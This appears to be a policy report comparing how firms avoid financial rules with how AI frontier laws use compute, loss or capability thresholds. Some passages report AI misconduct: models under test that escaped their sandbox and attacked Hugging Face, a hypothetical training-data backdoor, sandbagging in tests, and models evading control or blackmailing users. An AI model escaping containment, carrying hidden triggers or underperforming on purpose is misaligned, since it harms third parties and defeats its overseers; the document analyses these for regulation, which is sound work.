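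Firms have also changed their corporate form so that they no longer fit a legal definition. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 restricted the nonbank businesses of companies that controlled two or more banks, so companies that wanted such businesses controlled only one. Congress extended the law to them in 1970. It then defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits repayable on demand and made commercial loans, so companies began to buy banks and drop one of the two activities. The Federal Reserve tried to widen the definition, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that it lacked the power. Congress closed most of the gap the next year but left an exception, which commercial companies still use, for certain state-chartered lenders.

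The law's test of common control has lasted better. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, but the Federal Reserve can also find control below that level if the company has a controlling influence over the bank's management. If the percentage were the only test, an investor could avoid the law by buying 24.9%. The second part relies on the regulator's judgement, which makes the test harder to avoid but less predictable.

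The revenue test in California's frontier AI law uses versions of two of these repairs. It covers a whole year and counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer gains little by reducing its revenue in December or splitting it among subsidiaries. A developer that crosses the threshold still takes on all the additional duties at once.

### Renaming a guarantee

In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks avoided capital requirements on a much larger scale by renaming a promise. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, separate companies that banks set up to hold assets. A typical conduit bought loans or mortgage securities that ran for three to five years and paid for them by selling commercial paper, debt that fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. This kind of paper became the largest money market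 instrument in the United States, with $1.3 trillion outstanding in July 2007, more than the stock of Treasury bills.

The investors were mostly money market funds, which wanted safety, so the bank behind the conduit promised to repay them if the conduit could not. The amount of capital the bank needed depended on the type of promise. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, and it needed as much capital as if it had kept the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators regarded this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and at first required no capital for it.

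Banks then tied the definition of default to measures that move slowly, such as a credit rating or the share of borrowers behind on payments, so the exception almost never applied. Half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days, so investors could get their money back long before the assets were officially in default. At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank needed $80 million of capital to provide a credit guarantee on $1 billion of ordinary business loans. It needed no capital to provide a liquidity guarantee, which gave investors practically the same protection.

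The minimum capital ratio is an entity-based rule, but a bank calculates it by adding up charges on individual contracts. A bank may therefore be able to avoid a charge in the same way it would avoid an activity-based rule, by finding another contract that serves the same purpose but falls into a different category.

Acharya and colleagues report that 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper at the start of 2007. Liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it and credit guarantees only 13%. Citigroup's conduits held $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $91 billion.

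One study tested whether avoidance was the motive by examining 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets used more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. An increase in equity of 2.6% of assets went with a fall in such paper of about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average of 25% of equity. There was no such relationship for credit guarantees, which served the same purpose but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. This comparison makes the study persuasive, because a bank that simply wanted conduits as an investment could have used either guarantee. As further evidence, Spain and Portugal required the same capital whether a bank held assets itself or in a conduit, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

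Accountants were the first to try to fix the problem. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after its bankruptcy in 2001 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, began a review. In 2003 it told banks to include their conduits in their own accounts, which is called consolidation. The market stopped growing while banks waited to see what this would cost them.

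An exception in the accounting rule let a bank leave a conduit out of its accounts if someone else bore the conduit's expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. The expected loss on highly rated assets was tiny. A bank with a $10 billion conduit could qualify by selling an outside investor notes that absorbed the first $10 million of losses, about 0.1% of the assets. If the assets then lost 5%, or $500 million, the investor would lose $10 million and the bank would be liable for the other $490 million. Citibank restructured $93 billion of conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion on its balance sheet.

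Bank regulators weakened the repair further in July 2004 by permanently allowing banks to leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, even when accounting rules required consolidation. They now required capital for liquidity guarantees, but only a tenth of the normal amount, or $8 million in the example above. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. In Europe, new accounting standards made banks consolidate their conduits, but most regulators still calculated capital as if they had not.

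In August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors then stopped buying new paper, and the banks had to honor their guarantees. The amount of paper outstanding fell to $833 billion by December. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July had defaulted by the end of 2008, and that every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. The banks absorbed most of the losses, although they had held little or no capital against these risks. The study estimates the losses at $68 billion to $204 billion if the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value.

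A second set of changes addressed both weaknesses. In 2009 the accounting board replaced the expected-loss calculation with a new test, which required a bank to consolidate a vehicle if the bank directed the vehicle's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. In January 2010 American bank regulators withdrew the exemption from capital requirements. The market never returned to its former size, but investors had already left, so it is difficult to say how much the new rules contributed.

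### Turning swaps into futures

After the crisis, Congress regulated derivatives called swaps much more strictly. An airline that wants a fixed fuel price can sign a swap with a bank. The bank pays the airline when the market price is above an agreed level, and the airline pays the bank when it is below. The airline can get nearly the same protection from futures, standard contracts that trade on an exchange and already had their own rules.

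From October 2012, firms had to count the swaps they dealt in, and a firm whose total exceeded $8 billion over twelve months had to register as a swap dealer. Futures did not count towards the total. That same month the Intercontinental Exchange, a large trading venue for energy contracts, converted its cleared energy swaps into futures, which left traders with essentially the same positions.

For interest-rate contracts, the difference also affected collateral. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, had to collect enough collateral to cover five days of price changes on a swap but only one day on a future. If price changes are independent from day to day, their typical size grows with the square root of time, so a position held as a swap would need √5, or about 2.2, times as much collateral as the same position held as a future.

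The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates both types of contract, held a public meeting on the trend in January 2013. Bloomberg, which ran a trading platform for swaps, sued over the difference in collateral, but a judge dismissed the case because the company had not shown that the rule would injure it. The commission left the boundary in place, which was defensible because futures trade openly on exchanges and go through clearing houses, much of what Congress had wanted for swaps. The traders had moved from one regulated market to another, unlike the conduits, which had moved risk to where regulators required almost no capital.

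Banks also moved swaps abroad. The CFTC had applied many of its rules to a bank's foreign affiliate only if the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's trades, and several large banks removed the guarantees. In 2016 the commission extended its collateral rule for uncleared swaps to foreign swap dealers that appear in an American parent's consolidated accounts. It is easier for a bank to delete a guarantee from a contract than to remove a whole subsidiary from its accounts, although banks had kept conduits off their accounts when the accounting test was weak enough.

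### Paying interest through a partner

Banks and cryptocurrency companies are now arguing about stablecoins, digital tokens that are usually worth one dollar each. The company that issues a stablecoin backs it with bank deposits and government debt, and earns interest on them. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, forbids issuers to pay interest to holders. Banks had feared that customers would withdraw their deposits if issuers could pay interest.

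The ban on paying interest applies to the issuer, but most people hold stablecoins through an exchange. An issuer can share its earnings with the exchange, which then pays its customers a "reward" that may seem to them little different from interest. ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026) reports that the exchange Coinbase offered up to 3.5% on one stablecoin, USDC, while the average American savings account paid 0.38%.

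In August 2025, weeks after the law passed, banking groups asked Congress to close the gap, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The OCC, which supervises many of the issuers, proposed a rule in early 2026. It conceded that it could not identify all or even most of the arrangements that companies might use to avoid the ban, as the law firm Steptoe reported in *OCC Proposes GENIUS Act Implementing Rules*. Instead, it would presume a violation if an issuer had an arrangement to pay interest to an affiliate or related company, and that company had an arrangement to pay interest to customers solely for holding, using or keeping the coin (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). It would be up to the issuer to rebut the presumption.

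The OCC dropped this presumption from its final rule on 21 October 2026. Issuers still cannot pay interest, and the agency will judge rewards from other companies case by case. News reports differ on what this allows. According to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026), exchanges cannot pay rewards just for holding or using a stablecoin, but may be able to reward other activities, such as contributing coins to a pool that others trade against. ABC News reports that the rule lets exchanges pass on earnings to customers. The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism*, 2026), so nobody yet knows how strictly the OCC will apply it.

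The two industries disagreed mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. The Blockchain Association, a trade group, argued that the presumption went beyond the law and put that burden on its members. The American Bankers Association said that without the presumption, the rule would preserve the status quo for cryptocurrency platforms. Under a case-by-case approach, the OCC has to find each arrangement and show what is wrong with it, although the agency had already said it could not identify most of them.

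A Senate bill would have defined the boundary by economic substance. According to Roll Call, regulators would have had to allow rewards for genuine activities only if the rewards were not "economically or functionally equivalent" to interest on a bank deposit. Regulators could also have stopped payments they had previously allowed if community banks suffered a damaging loss of deposits. The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). In *What comes next for banks in a post-CLARITY Congress*, Williams (2026) thought it had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

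### Where avoidance stops paying

Firms have generally avoided entity-based rules by changing their size, reported figures, charter or ownership, and have avoided activity-based rules by renaming a contract or moving it to another company or country. The conduit, the most damaging case, combined the two because it was a separate company that also served to reclassify a guarantee. Regulators who guard against only one type may miss the other.

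The clearest success is the simple rule in Spain and Portugal, under which a bank saved no capital by using a conduit, so officials did not have to decide whether the conduit was genuine. Daily averaging works similarly because a bank gains almost nothing by shrinking for one day. Where regulators cannot remove the gain so simply, they need rules based on economic substance, but these depend on the details of the test and on someone having the information and the will to apply it. The accounting board had the right idea about conduits in 2003, but firms avoided its rule through a formula for expected losses.

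## How do rules based on model capability work, and how do they fail?

Banks escaped the accounting rule on conduits by satisfying its formula without changing who bore the risk. Capability-based rules for AI also use a number as a proxy for something harder to observe. Legislators worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, but the laws they have passed are mostly based on how much computation a developer used in training.

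### Two lines and three laws

The European Union's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is separate from its list of high-risk uses. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a study of how legislators have drafted such categories, a model falls into this one if technical tests, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

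If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer has to persuade the Commission otherwise. A model below this threshold can still enter the category through its test results or a Commission decision. The Commission may also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model in this category to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

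California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in effect since January 2026. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ training operations, and it has no other way to cover a capable model trained with less computing. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

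New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two numbers. It is not yet in force. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* gives 1 January 2027 as both its effective date and the deadline for large developers to register. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but only those above the revenue threshold must register and publish a safety framework. The state's public records law will not cover the incident reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

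The New York statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" describes the danger more directly than the law's trigger does. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A count of operations can't show whether a model will do any of these things, so the law uses the count to decide who has to look for these risks.

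The state laws are mainly about publishing and reporting. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports this approach in *Regulating the Frontier*, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

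training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The table gives some other sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California, New York)? |
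|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

Because the total is a product, halving the parameters and doubling the tokens gives the same result. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model could get below the European line by stopping at 8.3 trillion tokens, and would need about 83 trillion to reach California's. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only that fraction. If this model used 20 billion parameters at a time, training it on the same number of tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both lines.

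According to *Legal Considerations*, training compute is often considered the best available technical proxy because it correlates more closely with performance than model size or the amount of data does.

### Harms that nobody delegates

The strength of capability-based rules is that they apply even when no organisation has delegated a decision to AI. For example, a person who uses a chatbot to find a flaw in a hospital's software will not file an impact assessment, and the hospital may never have bought an AI system. Only the developer has a realistic chance to prevent this, because it can test the model's capabilities before release, train it to refuse and watch for suspicious accounts.

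That chance may disappear when someone copies the model. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run it. If a thief takes the weights, or the developer publishes them for download, the developer can no longer close an account or withdraw the model, and users can retrain it to stop it from refusing requests. A duty that begins when a business starts using the model comes too late in these cases. The duty has to apply to the developer while it still has the only copy, so something about the model or the developer must trigger it.

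Some dangers arise before a model has any customers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the test's infrastructure, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited.

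No deployer was involved, and nobody had authorised the models to attack a real company. A list of regulated decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance would not have covered the test. A rule that applied to OpenAI because of the models' capabilities could have required it to secure the test environment first, but the rule's effect would still depend on what it required. According to Bot Mutiny, New York's definition counts loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack like this one might not have to be reported under that heading.

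Developers also use their own models for ordinary business. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that runs a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. A decision-based rule about trading could cover that use, as they acknowledge, but only if the legislator had thought of it. They expect general-purpose models to open up new kinds of scientific and commercial activity, which makes it hard to list in advance every use to regulate.

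The case is also strong for flaws that enter during training and stay hidden. Suppose an attacker plants text in the training data so that a model behaves normally until a letter contains a certain phrase, and then approves whatever that letter asks for. An insurer that buys the model might test it on 10,000 old letters. If the phrase occurs in one letter in a million, the test has about a 1% chance of including it. If the phrase never occurs in ordinary letters, the chance is zero. The insurer can therefore test the decision it delegates conscientiously and still miss the flaw.

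The developer has the training data and can inspect the model from the inside, so it is better placed to find the flaw, although it may miss it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise argue that if an advanced system might defraud or blackmail its own users, it makes little sense to make those users responsible for preventing it. Inspecting each model once, at its developer, is also less work for a regulator. By their count, between five and ten American firms build the most advanced systems, while the businesses that use them are far too numerous to inspect one by one.

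All this shows that someone should examine powerful models before anyone delegates anything to them, but not that training compute identifies the right models or that they should be examined one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has been exposed to non-public data on biological threats. Each might pass a test by itself, and the risk comes from letting them work together. A capability-based rule would need duties that covered both models, even if only the first had triggered it.

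### Correcting the line in opposite directions

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, shows how difficult it is to make a number follow capability. The order contained two definitions of dangerous models. The first described capabilities. It covered large models that could perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or automating the discovery of software flaws. The second was a numerical threshold, to be used until the Department of Commerce wrote something better. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

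A developer could apply the placeholder threshold with a calculator, while the first definition required a judgement about what a model might do after someone modified it. The lower threshold for biological data was meant to restore some of that judgement, on the basis that computing used on one kind of data may be more dangerous than the same amount used on another.

California's legislators then tried two opposite corrections in one bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The version the state senate passed that May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The second test was meant to cover efficient models trained with fewer operations.

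Developers and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the final version replaced the performance test with a cost test. The performance test had extended the bill to models below the computing threshold, whereas the cost test narrowed it, because a model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. At the time the cost test excluded no models, because 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million anyway. But if the price of that much computing had later fallen to $25 million, a developer could have used 4 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applied.

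The two versions dealt with different errors. Dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold as algorithms improve, and ordinary models from small companies rise above it as computing becomes cheaper. Both can happen at once, so a law can cover a weaker older model and miss a more capable new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about covering ordinary models as well as missing dangerous ones, because regulators with few technical staff would have to divide their attention among a growing number of ordinary models.

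Regular updates could help with both, and Europe has an advantage here because the Commission can change the number without new legislation. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill itself set the $100 million figure. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. *Legal Considerations* warns that recent court decisions have made it harder for US federal agencies to update a definition quickly. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance, so an agency would need explicit permission to change the threshold.

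### When less computing produces a better model

In December 2026, data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed how far the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations had fallen behind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than that. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, these include systems that set new performance records, and Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms.

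*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that Anthropic also said the models used considerably less in many cases, and that an Anthropic employee clarified on social media that the figure includes training after the first stage. So the totals are not low because that later training was left out. A reply to the post points out that "most" is consistent with the very largest models having used more.

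In California, a company needs only one model above 10²⁶ to be a frontier developer, and if it also has enough revenue, it must publish a safety framework. Kaplan's statement therefore does not mean that Anthropic is outside the law. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, which excludes any model below the threshold, however capable it is. A competitor whose models were all efficient enough to stay below the threshold could fall outside the law altogether.

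Progress in algorithms can also bring models of a given ability below a computing threshold, even when no one is trying to avoid the rule. If better methods cut the computing needed for that ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In little more than two years, the computing needed would fall from California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to Europe's threshold of 10²⁵.

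One response is to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to such a proposal at the end of November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that it would impose costs on smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals. He also said that the proposed threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations. That estimate fits most Claude models poorly, according to figures Anthropic published four days later. His point about costs is stronger, because a lower threshold does cover more small companies, but a revenue threshold like California's can spare them most of the work.

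Under the revenue threshold, a new company with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and owe only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a test based on spending, which would cover such a company.

If developers began to stay just below the threshold, as banks have done, the public would gain less than it does when banks hold back. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations can make up the difference with better methods, so its model may be just as capable as one that crossed the threshold.

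### Replacing one proxy with another

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers average this over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions. They often report the result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

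Loss has an advantage over training compute because it measures the result of training. If a better algorithm produces a better model with the same compute, the loss falls. But loss covers only pretraining, and developers can add a great deal of ability afterward through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups. The three Claude models are stronger evidence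 than the OpenAI pair because they come from one company and differ mainly in what followed pretraining.

Pretraining progress can also speed up more than progress in measured capability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that gains in measured capability did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

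A developer could also manipulate the loss if a limit depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would have high perplexity despite its abilities, because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains the letter. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could be one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan warns that if developers could not improve pretraining, they might do more reinforcement learning instead, which may bring its own risks.

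*Legal Considerations* explains that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each proxy can take a rule further from its purpose, particularly when companies have a reason to target the metric. Using pretraining loss instead of compute partly closes the gap between the metric and capability, but not the gap between capability and risk.

### What counts as training

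Even if compute were a perfect proxy for capability, the law would have to specify which compute counts. When legislators first chose compute thresholds, pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute, so it hardly mattered how they treated the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that the later stages had grown to perhaps 10% to 20% of the total, and that many observers expected this share to keep growing. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, and this is 80% of a total of 1.125 × 10²⁶. The model exceeds the American threshold of 10²⁶ only if the law also counts the later stages.

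SB 53 settles that question by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several others. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. At two operations per parameter per token, a trillion-parameter model uses 10²⁵ operations to generate 5 trillion tokens, which is enough to reach the European threshold before the new model's training begins. A legislator could reasonably treat this computation as part of training, or as data production, like paying writers.

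Training runs also fail and restart from a saved copy. If a run loses its last tenth and repeats it, the developer has paid for that tenth twice, but the model has benefited only once. A developer may also try an experimental method that turns out to add nothing, and has to know whether to count the computing it used. A harder case involves AI systems that do AI research. A model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. The successor arguably owes its abilities to the first model's computing, but the same argument would apply to the successor's own successors, with no obvious place to stop.

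Models that keep learning while people use them raise a further problem. If a law counted all the computing such a model used, the total would soon depend mainly on how much people used it. The model with 200 billion parameters took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and needs about 4 × 10¹¹ to produce one token. It would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 205 trillion tokens of use, even if it had learned almost nothing from that use.

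Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions have answers, but object that each has several and that the law must clearly choose one while the methods keep changing. States could choose differently, so the same model could be covered in New York and exempt in California. A company near the threshold would have a reason to adopt whichever method gave the lowest total, and a regulator that suspected this would have to audit the company's training records.

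This objection is serious for models close to the threshold but unimportant for most others. Any counting method would cover a developer that uses 10²⁷ operations and exclude a university laboratory that uses 10²². When the rule requires only a notification or a transparency report, a legislator can also choose the more inclusive method and accept some unnecessary paperwork. The counting problem is a reason to provide clear guidance and keep duties light near the threshold. The loss of connection between compute and capability is a more serious problem because no counting method can fix it.

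### Gains at the time of use

A developer can also make a system more capable after training by letting it work longer on each question. OpenAI did this with its o1 models, and other leading developers soon followed. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time. Its training compute stays the same, so a threshold based on training compute cannot reflect the improvement.

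Answering a question takes far less computation than training the model. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations to produce a token, so writing a million tokens of reasoning before it answers a difficult question takes 4 × 10¹⁶. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens took 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 45 million times as many. A regulator who added the extra reasoning to the training total would see no difference, although the answer might be much better. Whoever runs the model decides how much computation it uses to answer, and that may be a customer or someone who stole the model rather than the developer.

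The same problem appears when many small models work together. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and runs a hundred copies, one of which divides up a task and gives the pieces to the others. The count covers only training, so it stays at 5 × 10²⁴, below every threshold, however many copies the developer runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a good law should not assume such a group is less dangerous than one large model. They point to OpenAI's small reasoning models as likely candidates for this work because they are cheap to run. One of them, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release.

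Training still matters, because a model that has learned no chemistry will not design a molecule just by thinking for longer. But a regulator cannot treat a model's capability as a fixed quantity that the developer certifies once, because a test result describes a model with a particular set of tools, amount of time and number of copies. If a deployer changes any of these, the resulting system has not been tested.

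### Measuring capability directly

If compute and loss are poor stand-ins for capability, regulators could measure capability directly. The AI Act already allows this, and the first version of SB 1047 would have allowed it too. Measurement has improved enough that the proposal should be taken seriously.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the index and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person, showed a 40% acceleration from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve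 predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the study attributes to reasoning models. A training threshold is most likely to miss the gains of these models.

Such an index can rank models and show a trend, but it is less precise about which side of a threshold a model falls on. Epoch AI gave Google's November 2025 model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law had set its threshold at 155, the best estimate would have put the model just below it, but nobody could have been confident that it belonged there. A developer facing heavy duties would dispute the result, much as MetLife disputed its designation.

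Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. No existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does, and each benchmark measures something related to capability but not identical to it. This is a bigger problem for claims about how fast AI is improving than for a trigger, which only needs to sort models into those above a line and those below. But a trigger is still affected, because a different choice of benchmarks may rank the models differently. A general index also averages over many skills, while the harms in New York's definition depend on a few specific ones, so a regulator would want separate tests for biology, cyberattacks and evading control.

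Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it cannot. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a cyberattack, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who tried a model with that success rate 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers may also lack the right tools or the patience to find the best method, and models may underperform during tests.

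Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to a law triggered by dangerous properties because these properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to recognise, and researchers still disagree about which ones should cause concern. They add that such a law would discourage developers from looking for these properties. This could leave the public knowing less about the risks, since it relies on large developers for much of what it knows about them.

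The second objection is decisive against a law triggered only by the developer's own test results. It is weaker if something else determines who has to test, as training compute does in Heim and Koessler's plan. A developer could still test half-heartedly, so the law would need to set standards for the tests or have someone else run them.

Outside evaluators have begun to do this kind of work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal information to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which can't be determined from a count of training operations. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removal and publish its main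 conclusions. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence was open to several plausible readings. An outside evaluator with internal information can therefore judge capability, but other outsiders have to take much of that judgement on trust.

Testing also has risks. The July attack on Hugging Face began as a test of a capability that a regulator would want to know about. A law that requires developers to test how well their models can break into computers must also require them to run those tests somewhere secure, and that duty must apply before anyone has seen the results.

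Anthropic now proposes combining several measures, which Radar Digital lists as tests of what the finished model can do, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. The proposal also includes independent evaluators with access to the company's internal processes. These measures are a sounder basis for deciding what a developer must do than any count of operations, but using them to decide when the rules apply is partly circular. Evaluators can test a released model as any customer can, but they need the company to give them access to one that exists only inside it. The law therefore has to require that access on some ground other than the test results.

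## How do rules based on delegated decisions work?

A decision-based rule applies to a system because of the decisions delegated to it, so applying the rule doesn't require estimating what the model can do. If a bank uses a system to refuse loans, the rule applies whether the system runs on the newest model or a ten-year-old formula. Legislators do have to decide which decisions count, and how much of the work a person must do before a decision no longer counts as the system's. Five current or forthcoming rules in Europe and the United States differ on these points.

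### When a score counts as a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

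Because of the word "solely", the article does not apply when a person decides, so organisations could avoid it by adding a human reviewer. European data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that token review is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewer must have real authority as well as formal authority.

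In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule even harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

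The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could not get a proper explanation of the refusal, because the applicant would have no right to one from the agency and the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

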